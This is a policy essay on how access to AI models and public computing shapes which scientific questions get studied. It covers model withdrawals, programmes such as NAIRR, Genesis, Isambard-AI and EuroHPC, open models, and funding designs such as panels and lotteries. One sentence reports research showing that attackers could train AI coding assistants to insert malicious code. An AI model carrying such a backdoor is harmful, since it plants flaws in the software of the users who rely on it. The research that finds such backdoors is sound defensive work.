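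Officials feared that hackers would use the models to find software flaws and attack essential computer networks. Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos's abilities earlier in the year, so the government had reason to take the danger seriously. Giving defenders a head start is also sensible, because they can repair flaws before attackers find them. A delay of weeks can help even if other models catch up within months.

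The reasons for withdrawing Fable 5 were weaker. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. If he is right, the withdrawal kept a useful tool from scientists without taking much away from attackers. Stamos is also an executive at an AI security company, and the government may have had information he lacked. But the government did not give outsiders enough evidence to check its decision.

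Withdrawing a model affects every field that uses it, because the same model that finds software flaws also helps with research on knots and parasites. A filter on hacking requests would have let most other research continue, though people might have found ways around it. The stronger a model is across subjects, the more research stops when a government withdraws it over a danger in one of them.

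The lost time itself mattered little for most projects. Nineteen days is less than 2% of a three-year grant, and the parasitologist could have gone back to an older model. A team midway through a long experiment that depended on one model could have lost more, because switching models might have made its earlier and later results hard to compare.

Uncertainty about access probably does more harm than a single interruption. A scientist planning three years of work needs to know whether her model will still be available, and in June nobody could say when Fable 5 would return. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were choosing users company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A published rule with time limits and reasons could have served the same security purpose and let scientists plan.

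Delaying a model's public release also puts its owner further ahead. While only about 20 customers had GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could presumably keep using it for its own research. A government that restricts only outside access to a model may reduce the risk of attacks, but it also gives the company that built it more time to work on the questions the model can answer before most others can use it.

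## Public computing for research: how much there is and who allocates it

A scientist who runs an open-weight model herself is much harder to cut off than one who uses a private model over the internet, but she needs chips. Several governments lend researchers time on them. The main programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Union together cost less than 1% of what four American companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Depending on the programme, a panel of scientists, a government department or the company that supplied the chips decides what they are used for.

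### The National AI Research Resource

In 2020 the US Congress set up a task force to design a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for researchers who could not afford their own equipment. The American Institute of Physics reports that the task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion. The National Science Foundation launched a much cheaper pilot in January 2024, using existing agency money and contributions from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

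The NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that the government already pays for, mostly at universities, and passes on credits from companies. It has no supercomputer of its own. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists machines with about 1,360 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, which dates from 2022, about 870 older A100s and some 1,200 weaker chips. Other NSF programmes use many of the same machines, so NAIRR projects get only part of their time.

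Researchers at American universities, nonprofits, public agencies and start-ups with federal grants can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. A project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and publish its results openly. Applicants submit a three-page proposal, which at least two reviewers read. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the criteria: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need for the equipment, the team's experience and a sound estimate of the computing required.

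Reviewers using these criteria judge a request for equipment, not whether one applicant's question matters more than another's. Someone else has often judged the science already. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reports that NAIRR researchers had funding from 11 federal agencies, as well as from foundations and nonprofits. A scientist turned down by every funder can still apply, but she has to show reviewers that her method is sound without a grant as evidence.

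The pilot at first gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, and to uses of AI in health, the environment and sustainable infrastructure. By September 2025, under a new administration, the NAIRR had six focus areas, none of which named health or the environment. Trust and security remained, alongside automated experiments, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and training. Since most of these are methods, a climate scientist can still qualify by combining AI with a simulation. The parasitologist could qualify by using AI to search for drugs.

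Companies become involved after the reviewers have finished. A committee with a representative of every public and private supplier then matches the successful projects to machines and may change the amount of computing each receives. Applicants who want only government equipment can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. In a newer scheme called Deep Partnerships, a company works closely with selected projects, and the subjects and deadlines vary by company. This probably gives the company much more say over the research question than it has in the main scheme.

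Suppliers can also withdraw their offers. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers by September 2025 and had not resumed them by January 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic were still offering access to their models. By the end of March 2025, the pilot had approved about 350 projects. Of these, 172 were using industry resources and 266 were using government ones, with some using both, so about half depended at least partly on a company's contribution.

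Those 350 projects came from more than 600 requests, an approval rate of at most 58%. A scientist with a modest, well-prepared request therefore has a reasonable chance. The rate is a poorer guide to how much computing researchers want, because those who need far more than the NAIRR can offer are unlikely to apply.

In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting service, with help from the University of Texas at Austin. The new operations centre will run one national portal, train users and set up a forum where they can say what they need. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers coordination and cannot pay for research or new infrastructure. The NSF separately plans to add capacity, with about $100 million for state and regional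 centres and a $457 million computing facility in Texas that it expects to open in fiscal year 2027.

Congress has also considered writing the NAIRR into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do this, the CREATE AI Act, by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Roll Call (2026) describes another bipartisan draft that would also override many state AI laws. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to object to public computing itself, so its supporters have reason to keep it separate from the argument over state laws.

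### The Genesis Mission

The NAIRR lets researchers bring their own questions, whereas the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, starts with a list of national challenges. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform of data, AI models and supercomputers that research teams use to work on those challenges. In July 2026 the administration announced 18 challenges and more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

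The challenges include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, microchips and the analysis of old space data. Three concern nuclear weapons or tracing nuclear material. One is to develop better ways to find new uses for existing drugs, which is what the parasitologist wants to do. But it is listed under "Helping Americans Live Longer, Healthier Lives", and hardly any Americans have the disease she studies. Reviewers might accept her drug as a good test of the method, but nothing in the challenge would give it priority.

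The Department of Energy offered $293 million to the first Genesis Mission research teams. MeriTalk reports that it received about 5,000 submissions, compared with the few hundred that a major call usually draws. It chose 278 projects, fewer than 6% of the submissions. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Later awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The approval rate is far below the NAIRR's, but Genesis attracts more applicants because it gives teams research money as well as computing.

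The White House and the departments pick the challenges, and reviewers then judge the project proposals on merit. The Department of Energy negotiates with the winners before paying them and can cancel a selection for any reason during those talks.

The largest award, $60 million over three years, is equal to a fifth of the money in the original call. It went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Prometheus aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. Other teams are studying how to separate rare earth elements, predict space weather, store nuclear waste and keep particle accelerators running. The political choice of challenges has tilted the programme towards energy, but it still funds some physics with no obvious product.

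The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that most of the early Genesis funding came out of the department's regular budget, including work that its Office of Science already supported. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The administration's 2027 budget request, however, would have moved money from research to computing. It proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13% and its biological and environmental research by 54%, while seeking $1.2 billion for quantum computing and three AI supercomputers called Lux, Equinox and Solstice (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*).

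Cutting measurement to pay for chips can be a bad trade even for AI. The request would have closed a facility that measures clouds and atmospheric radiation, and an AI climate model needs such measurements for training. The request also gives some support to Jeannot's complaint that the administration has built its view of climate science into the programme.

The House of Representatives resisted with a spending bill that gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than the year before, and no money to the new office that was to receive the $1.2 billion, according to a House Science Committee briefing. Lux, which uses AMD chips, still went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November. Its uses range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*).

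Companies and other outside partners have promised Genesis more than $800 million, nearly three times what the department offered in its call to researchers. The Department of Energy (2026) includes compute, credits, access to AI models, expertise and some cash in this total, but does not break it down. A credit costs a company less than its list price, especially if the chips would otherwise sit idle, so the true value is probably lower. The contributions still give suppliers influence, because teams will tend to use the models on the platform and will find it easier to ask the questions those models are good at.

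Skinner (2026) reports that, as part of Genesis, the NSF is spending $400 million over four years on 20 automated laboratories that scientists can program remotely. These may do more for laboratory science than additional chips would. For example, a parasitologist at a small college could test a drug on cells without owning the equipment, if the laboratories accept her organisms. The Department of Defense expects to put over $1.3 billion into Genesis in fiscal year 2027 alone, so military needs are likely to strongly influence the programme as a whole.

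### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two machines. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, four times the number of comparable chips on the NAIRR's list. Dawn, in Cambridge, opened with about 1,000 Intel chips. In 2025 the government promised another £1 billion to increase the country's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

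British researchers have been able to ask UKRI for up to 10,000 chip-hours through a short application, enough to run about five chips continuously for three months. Ministers also accepted a proposal in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 to appoint programme directors with wide freedom to direct computing towards national missions. A good director could back an unfashionable question in a week, while a panel might take months and then say no. A director could also ignore a whole field for years, though this would be less likely to leave the field without computing if there were several directors with different interests.

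The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, a body with a budget of around €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Leonardo in Italy has nearly 14,000 older Nvidia chips, and LUMI in Finland has about 12,000 from AMD. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites for AI factories, centres that offer computing time and technical help, mainly to start-ups and small companies but also to scientists.

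The EU allocates a share of the time on each large European public computer in proportion to what it paid, up to half, and relies on peer reviewers to choose among scientific projects. The host country allocates the rest by its own rules. A German chemist whom the European reviewers reject can therefore apply to a German panel for time on the same computer. This means that two panels set research priorities for a single machine, although they may well favor the same kinds of work.

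In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE is meant to bring together computing, data, researchers and money for AI in science. The Commission also planned to spend €600 million on scientists' access to computing. The pilot funds and coordinates research but does not include a supercomputer, so its users will depend on whatever share of EuroHPC's machines scientists can get.

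| | Who sets the subjects | Who chooses the projects | What suppliers can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | NSF and other agencies, through six broad focus areas | Peer reviewers, then a matching committee | Which resources a project gets; Deep Partnerships; whether their own offers continue |
| Genesis | The White House and government departments | Merit reviewers, with the last word to the Department of Energy | Which private models and credits teams can use |
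| UK AI Research Resource | Ministers for national missions; applicants for small requests | UKRI, and programme directors for missions | Little once the government owns the machine |
| EuroHPC | The EU and host countries | Peer reviewers for the EU's share of scientific time; host countries for theirs | Little once the public owner has the machine |

### Three hours of private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. That is about $2 billion a day.

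Governments rarely publish a single yearly figure for a computing programme, so the table relies on some generous assumptions. Because the NAIRR has no complete budget of its own, the table gives both the cost of its operations centre and the whole budget of the NSF office that pays for research computing, which NSF (2026) puts at $249 million for fiscal year 2025. The table spreads the British promise over five years and EuroHPC's budget over seven, and treats all $5 billion of Genesis as one year's spending.

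| Public programme | Cost counted for one year | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $7 million | 5 minutes |
| NSF's whole research-computing office | $249 million | 3 hours |
| UK expansion | About $270 million | 3 hours |
| EuroHPC | About $1.2 billion | 14 hours |
| Genesis | At most about $5 billion | 2.5 days |

The public items in the table add up to about $6.7 billion, or 0.9% of the companies' total. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies use most of their chips to serve customers or build products, though scientists rent some of them. The table omits the computers that universities buy for themselves and most of the Department of Energy's older supercomputers. The department's scientific computing programme received $1.12 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s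 Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Adding that would bring the public total to about 1.1% of the companies' total. The table also mixes running costs with construction costs.

A fairer comparison would count only the compute that companies use for science, but they don't publish that figure. The mathematics release is one clue to it. Even at the top of the rough estimate given earlier, one year of the NSF computing office's budget could have paid for OpenAI's attempts about 60 times, if the model had been for sale.

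### Public machines and public models

A scientist with access to a public computer still needs a model to run on it. The owners of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves, so the NAIRR can offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only as credits for services that the companies control and can withdraw. A public model removes that dependence because a public body or a nonprofit trains it and lets anyone download, study and change it.

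In September 2025, the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 GH200 chips. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The institutions published the weights, the training code and a full account of the data. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which large companies had little reason to favour.

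The larger version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours to train. JUPITER could do that in ten or eleven days if it ran nothing else and lost no time. The 1,360 best chips on the NAIRR's list would need six months, and nobody else could use them during that time. Europe could therefore train a model like Apertus on its public machines fairly often, but the NAIRR would have to turn away most of its users to train one.

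In the United States, the closest equivalent is a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for science, in fields such as biology and materials. The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 already publishes the weights, data and code of its Olmo models. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it benefits if more people build them, whatever the research topic. That makes it a safer funder than a company selling a rival model, but it is paying for about half the project, and Ai2 would struggle to replace it.

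Neither Apertus nor Ai2's Olmo 3 is close to the frontier in ability. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Even those trail private models on hard research, as Kimi K3's result in First Proof showed. Apertus and Olmo 3 are smaller and older than Kimi K3, so it would be surprising if either did better. A mathematician who wants a proof this year would do better with a private model.

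Open models are better for some other questions. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a model worked out a reaction or had simply read about it. She can search Olmo's training data, but she would have to trust the owner of a private model. She can also repeat her experiment on the same weights in ten years. The NSF's National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine and alter the inner workings of very large models, which the owners of private models seldom allow. Public equipment lets researchers investigate these questions, which they could not do just by paying OpenAI.

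The Department of Energy is also releasing open-weight models for science. In a narrow field, a small model trained on the right measurements can be more useful than a frontier model, as AlphaFold was for predicting protein shapes. Governments own many of the best scientific datasets, so they may make better use of their limited chips by training specialised models than by training a general model that lags behind the frontier.

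### Whether small amounts are enough

Sceptics can fairly say that programmes this small will never rival the companies. But many scientific questions don't need them to. The NAIRR's training slides include a model application that asks for no chips at all. A team that runs a public data service for about a million monthly users wanted to add a chatbot, and needed 50 million tokens of input and 75 million of output a month. At $5 and $15 per million tokens, that comes to $250 plus $1,125, or $16,500 a year. (The sample application itself arrives at $16,000, after a small slip in the sums.)

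Another sample application asks for 50,000 hours on Nvidia chips and 25,000 on Intel's to train and test a scientific model about 200 times. The Nvidia hours are equivalent to running about six chips for a year. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $100,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but trivial for a national programme. At Cornell University, a start-up allocation was enough to test how well AI systems can untie knots in a simulated rope. The systems managed simple knots but did worse as the knots got harder.

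Some questions need a great deal of computing. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives large blocks of supercomputer time to selected projects. One nuclear physics project has a million node-hours on Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge, and time on two other machines (INCITE, 2026). Each Frontier node has four AMD chips, so the Frontier award is 4 million chip-hours, or 80 times the Nvidia hours in the NAIRR sample. Antypas suggests that researchers may have to form consortia for work on the largest scale. Members of a consortium can pool their allocations, but they then have to agree on a question.

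The reply to the sceptics also gets weaker as research becomes more automated. A biologist who once needed a few chip-hours to analyse her data might soon want a hundred agents to plan and check her experiments for a month. If a rival company runs 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, a small public allocation won't let her compete, though it may still be plenty for a neglected question, where she has no rival.

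The parasitologist needs money for laboratory and clinical work more than she needs computing. She would be worse off if a government doubled the NAIRR but halved the budget for tropical medicine.

### What the users have studied

Published examples suggest that researchers use public compute for a wide range of subjects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team training a model to recognise crop pests, weeds and plant diseases from 134 million pairs of images and text. Researchers in San Diego are automating the planning of internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could train AI coding assistants to insert malicious code into otherwise normal-looking programs. Other projects track wildfire smoke with drones or study how compression affects a language model. In Bristol, early users of Isambard-AI worked on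 spotting illness in dairy cows and on detecting skin cancer in people with darker skin.

Several of these would be hard to sell. A company that makes coding assistants has little reason to publicise a new way to corrupt them, and the people who most need a pest detector may be unable to pay for one. The mix also resembles the academic papers that Klinger and colleagues studied, which dealt with medical images and patient care more often than company papers did. But the NSF picked its examples to show the programme at its best. Some of the researchers might also have found the chips elsewhere, although the NSF reports that many teams would have found the work difficult or impossible without the NAIRR.

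A proper test is possible because the NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract, leader and allocated resources. Researchers could sort the projects by topic, as Klinger and colleagues did with AI papers, and compare them with the topics of unsuccessful applicants and of company laboratories. They could also check whether projects that use a company's credits differ from those on government machines. If the two groups cover similar topics, the suppliers' seats on the matching committee probably matter little.

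The nuclear physics project on Frontier shows a different way of choosing, in which scientists settle their field's priorities before anyone applies for computer time, and the allocation follows. The project's leaders justify their request by citing the field's 2023 long-range plan, which American nuclear physicists drew up together to advise the government. Physicists who share a few enormous machines have had decades of practice at agreeing on priorities. Parasitologists have never needed to agree on such a plan, so they would start at a disadvantage in a contest for large blocks of compute.

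## Institutional designs that keep priority-setting plural

The rules for sharing out money, compute and access affect who chooses scientific questions at least as much as the amount of public computing does. A single panel could allocate all public computing according to its own tastes, so adding more would not by itself give more people a say. The table compares five designs that could help, using four tests.

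| Design | Who can propose a question | Who selects | Can a supplier withdraw? | Do unprofitable questions get resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent allocators | Anyone eligible for at least one of them | Each allocator, by its own criteria | Yes, but the others remain | Yes, if one allocator wants them |
| Compute credits valid with any supplier | Anyone who receives credits | Whoever hands out the credits | Yes, but the user can go elsewhere | Yes, but only computing |
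| Lottery among sound proposals | Anyone eligible | Reviewers set a minimum standard, then chance decides | Depends on who pays | Yes, if they meet the standard |
| Legal duty to give researchers access | Researchers who meet the legal conditions | A regulator | Not lawfully | They get access but no money |
| Company money spent by an independent body | Anyone the body admits | The body | Yes, unless the company has paid in advance | Yes, if the body wants them and the gift allows it |

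### Five panels and one ranking

Suppose that any given panel has a 10% chance of backing an unusual question, such as whether the parasitologist's cheap drug works. With one panel, she gets her money 10% of the time. With five panels that judge independently, her chance follows from the probability that all of them refuse:

**chance of at least one grant = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%**

If all five panels used the same AI system to rank proposals and funded its top choices, they would all accept her or all refuse her, so her chance would return to 10%. If they followed the shared ranking in half of their funding rounds and judged independently in the rest, her chance would be about 25%.

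In both cases, an average of 0.5 panels back her question (five panels at 10% each). When the panels are independent, that support usually comes from one panel at a time, but when they share a ranking, all five back her 10% of the time and none do the rest of the time. Seskir raises a similar worry about AI systems that summarise a field, since several agents repeating one interpretation can look like agreement among several judges. Buying models from different suppliers may not make the panels independent if those models learned from the same papers. Funders could test this by giving every panel the same proposals and measuring how often they agree.

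The 41% figure also assumes that each added panel has its own full budget. If a government instead split one panel's budget five ways and every panel read every proposal, each could fund only a fifth as many. The parasitologist's chance with each panel might fall to 2%, giving her a 9.6% chance of at least one grant, slightly below the 10% she had with a single panel. More panels therefore help mainly when they have different priorities. If one of the five existed to fund research on neglected diseases and accepted 30% of sound proposals on them, she would have a 30% chance even if the other four never funded parasite research.

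A partner can also add its own research question to someone else's programme. *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026) repeats a report that Japan joined the Genesis Mission on condition that AI for mathematics became a priority. The evidence is second-hand, from notes of a meeting at which David Spergel discussed Japan's role.

Members of the public can also allocate research funding. Seskir describes a team that failed to win grants for a reference genome of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard, and raised the money through a crowdfunding site. The genome then enabled further work on the animal's sex chromosomes. Crowdfunding might raise less for species with less public appeal, such as parasitic worms.

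### When DuPont opened up its mice

The best causal evidence that access changes which questions scientists ask comes from research with laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering these mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year on their progress. In 1998 and 1999 the company signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

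In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who use a type of engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it. They tracked citations to 2,171 such papers up to 2006. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Access to the other 2,041 had not changed, so citations to their papers indicate what would probably have happened to the 130 without the agreements.

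| Citations to the newly opened mice | Change relative to the other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From senior authors who had never cited the mouse | +38% |
| From senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |
| From institutions that had never cited it | +27% |
| Keywords never before linked to the mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to it | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

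Cheaper access therefore brought in new people, and research on the mice spread to new subjects. The rise in new keywords reached 41% from about the fifth year after each agreement. Keywords are a crude measure of research questions, and some scientists cite a mouse without using it. But neither problem explains why the change appeared only in research on the mice covered by the agreements.

The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) finds no fall in the invention of new research mice after access became easier, even though inventors could earn less from them.

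The two agreements had different effects. Few scientists could get Cre-lox mice before 1998. Afterwards, citations to them in basic research journals rose by 120%, while those in applied journals did not change. Onco mice were already available from a nonprofit laboratory, but researchers had to negotiate further licences as their work approached a product. For these mice, citations in applied journals rose by 57% and those in basic journals did not change significantly. The Cre-lox figure rests on only 28 mice, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI company could hold back applied research by claiming a share of the discoveries, even if it let everybody use its model.

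Nearly all the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, where scientists usually have some freedom to choose their work. Cheap access would probably have done less to widen the range of questions studied in laboratories where a manager assigns them.

### Satellite pictures and a freshwater snail

A second study concerns data from the American Landsat satellites, which have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the government handed the programme to a private company, which charged $4,400 an image and banned users from sharing. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

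*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) analysed about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The researchers divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others. Cheaper access should matter most for blocks with more good images. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that the 1995 change tripled the number of papers on well-covered blocks relative to poorly covered ones, from a very low base. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold.

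Researchers at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries accounted for much of the growth. Papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 places that nobody had studied with it before, compared with 1,965 in papers by established users. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each paper was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Their abstracts averaged 2.49 new words, compared with 1.73 for established users.

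One cluster of new words concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail, and schistosomiasis, the parasitic disease it helps to spread. Nagaraj and colleagues mention a Chinese study that used Landsat to examine the snail in Sichuan province, a topic that Western scientists might have ignored. The parasitologist's situation is very similar, since in both cases somebody with a local question got a tool that an owner had priced for richer customers.

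The evidence on new places and topics is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues call it descriptive because it doesn't use the comparison between blocks. Chinese science was growing quickly in the 1990s, and some of the newcomers might have found other data. The study also can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of the right to share.

Adding another user costs little when the resource is mice, which breed, or images, which can be copied. But each question to an AI model uses compute that someone has to pay for. The studies of mice and images are therefore better evidence for open weights and open datasets than for opening private models, since a poor laboratory might be allowed to use a private model but be unable to pay for it. *To enhance sustainable development goal research, open up commercial satellite image archives* calls for private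 companies to make their images available too.

### A legal right of access

DuPont agreed to share its mice, but a government can also compel access. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator tells the platform to give her the data. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, so it cannot refuse on the grounds that the question is embarrassing.

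Article 40 handles selection and withdrawal well, but it covers a narrow range of questions. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or what platforms do about them. A parasitologist could not use it to get help with a drug, because it only gives access to data for studying a platform's risks.

A similar law for AI could give researchers a right to examine models, including records of what the models refuse to do. This would help people who study AI itself, whose needs the companies' access programmes mostly don't meet. Parasitologists would gain more from a right to use models. A law could, for example, require any company that publishes scientific results from an internal model to sell qualified researchers access to it within a few months, on ordinary commercial terms. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to sell access to the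 model behind its October mathematics release to researchers with other questions.

Such a law would need an exception for dangerous models, and companies would have an incentive to interpret that exception too broadly. A company could also avoid the law by keeping its best model out of the country that passed it, or by not publishing results. If the law applied whenever a company used a model for research, published or not, withholding results would no longer avoid it, but the law would be harder to enforce.

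### Credits that a scientist can take elsewhere

Most donated credits can be spent only with the company that gives them. A public agency could instead give a researcher $5,000 of credit to spend with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on rented chips for an open-weight model. If one supplier withdrew its model or blocked her topic, she could spend the rest of the credit with another. Suppliers would also have a reason to compete for scientists.

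The drawback of portable credits is that they would cost taxpayers far more than accepting a gift, even if a government could negotiate a discount. At list price, the free access that OpenAI offered 100,000 academics in July would cost $240 million, almost as much as the yearly budget of the NSF office that pays for research computing.

Switching suppliers can also disrupt a long experiment, and several of them may block the same biology questions. Credits also can't buy a model that its owner doesn't sell. They protect a scientist from one company's decision, but not from a decision all the companies share or a government order that covers them all.

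### Time to fail

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but advised Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Capecchi put nearly all the money into it anyway. The method worked, led to the "knock-out" mice that made up most of the comparison group in the DuPont study, and earned Capecchi a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use the story to introduce a test of whether scientists explore more when their funder expects some failures.

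In the United States, a standard NIH grant for biology lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, instead appoints scientists, typically for five years, and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose the appointment get two more years of funding to wind down.

HHMI picks outstanding people, who would probably have done well anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared how output changed for 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists and dropped 49 people who had no good match.

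HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The difference appeared only after four or five years. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They worked on newer topics, and the keywords of their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier papers.

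The blog Nintil doubts that the effect is as large as reported and that the method would work beyond a narrow elite. Some caution is warranted, because HHMI scientists had generous budgets and, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, produced no more papers per dollar. The selectors may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The change in topics is harder to explain by money alone, so flexible funding probably encourages exploration, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

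The study also suggests a possible reason to have independent funders. When HHMI scientists applied to the NIH, its reviewers scored their proposals worse than those of the prizewinners. The HHMI scientists may have put less effort into applications they didn't need. But if the reviewers disliked adventurous plans, some excellent work got done only because another funder had different preferences.

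Flexible money would be particularly useful when a company can answer a question overnight. A mathematician with a three-year grant to study one problem is stuck if a model solves it in the first month, unless the funder lets her move to another. HHMI's method does less for unknown scientists. Universities nominate the candidates, each university has few places, and the judges look for an impressive record, so they would seldom consider a parasitologist at a small college.

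### Drawing lots

A lottery can help people without an impressive record. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, finds 60 of them sound and can pay for 20. If it draws lots among the 60, each has a one-in-three chance. An unusual proposal that would have had a 10% chance with a panel becomes more than three times as likely to be funded, and the panel's favourites become less likely to be funded.

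The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants partly by lottery since 2022. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the grants are worth £10,000 and that rejected applicants accept the result more readily. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicants, winners and their universities all became more diverse, and that the lottery will continue until 2028. Before the trial, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, and both shares then rose.

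A German foundation for university teaching asks applicants for a summary of at most 1,500 characters, then draws lots before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) describes a study that compared results before and after the foundation adopted the lottery. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, and the study found that the method can also cut costs and reduce the work of applying.

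The order of the lottery and the panel review matters for unusual questions. Drawing lots first saves people from writing long proposals that fail, but the applicants who are drawn still face a panel that may dislike an odd idea. Drawing lots last stops the panel from ranking sound proposals. It protects the parasitologist only if reviewers keep the minimum standard low, since they could call a question unsound because they find it dull.

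Both evaluations are before-and-after comparisons, so publicity or other changes may explain part of the results. They also count who applied and who won, but don't measure whether the winners studied different things. It is plausible that they did, because newcomers in the Landsat study brought new topics, but a funder could check by comparing the winners' subjects with those of sound proposals that lost the draw. If an AI model can write a sound-looking proposal in minutes, people can also flood a lottery with entries, so funders would need to limit how many each person submits.

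### Company money and who spends it

A company can pay for research without choosing it if an independent body decides how to spend the money. That body's freedom to choose depends on the purpose of the gift. For instance, OpenAI's contribution to the Simons Foundation supports independently run work on AI-generated results. The foundation can choose among those results, but the contribution doesn't fund mathematicians working on unrelated questions.

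A company can also steer a field through the people it chooses. Seskir reports that on 25 October the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned that if companies pick the mathematicians who interpret their results, researchers may start to follow the companies' priorities. The next day OpenAI announced outside working groups that would control their own conclusions. It acknowledged that its choice of the first organisers would affect who took part and who got early access.

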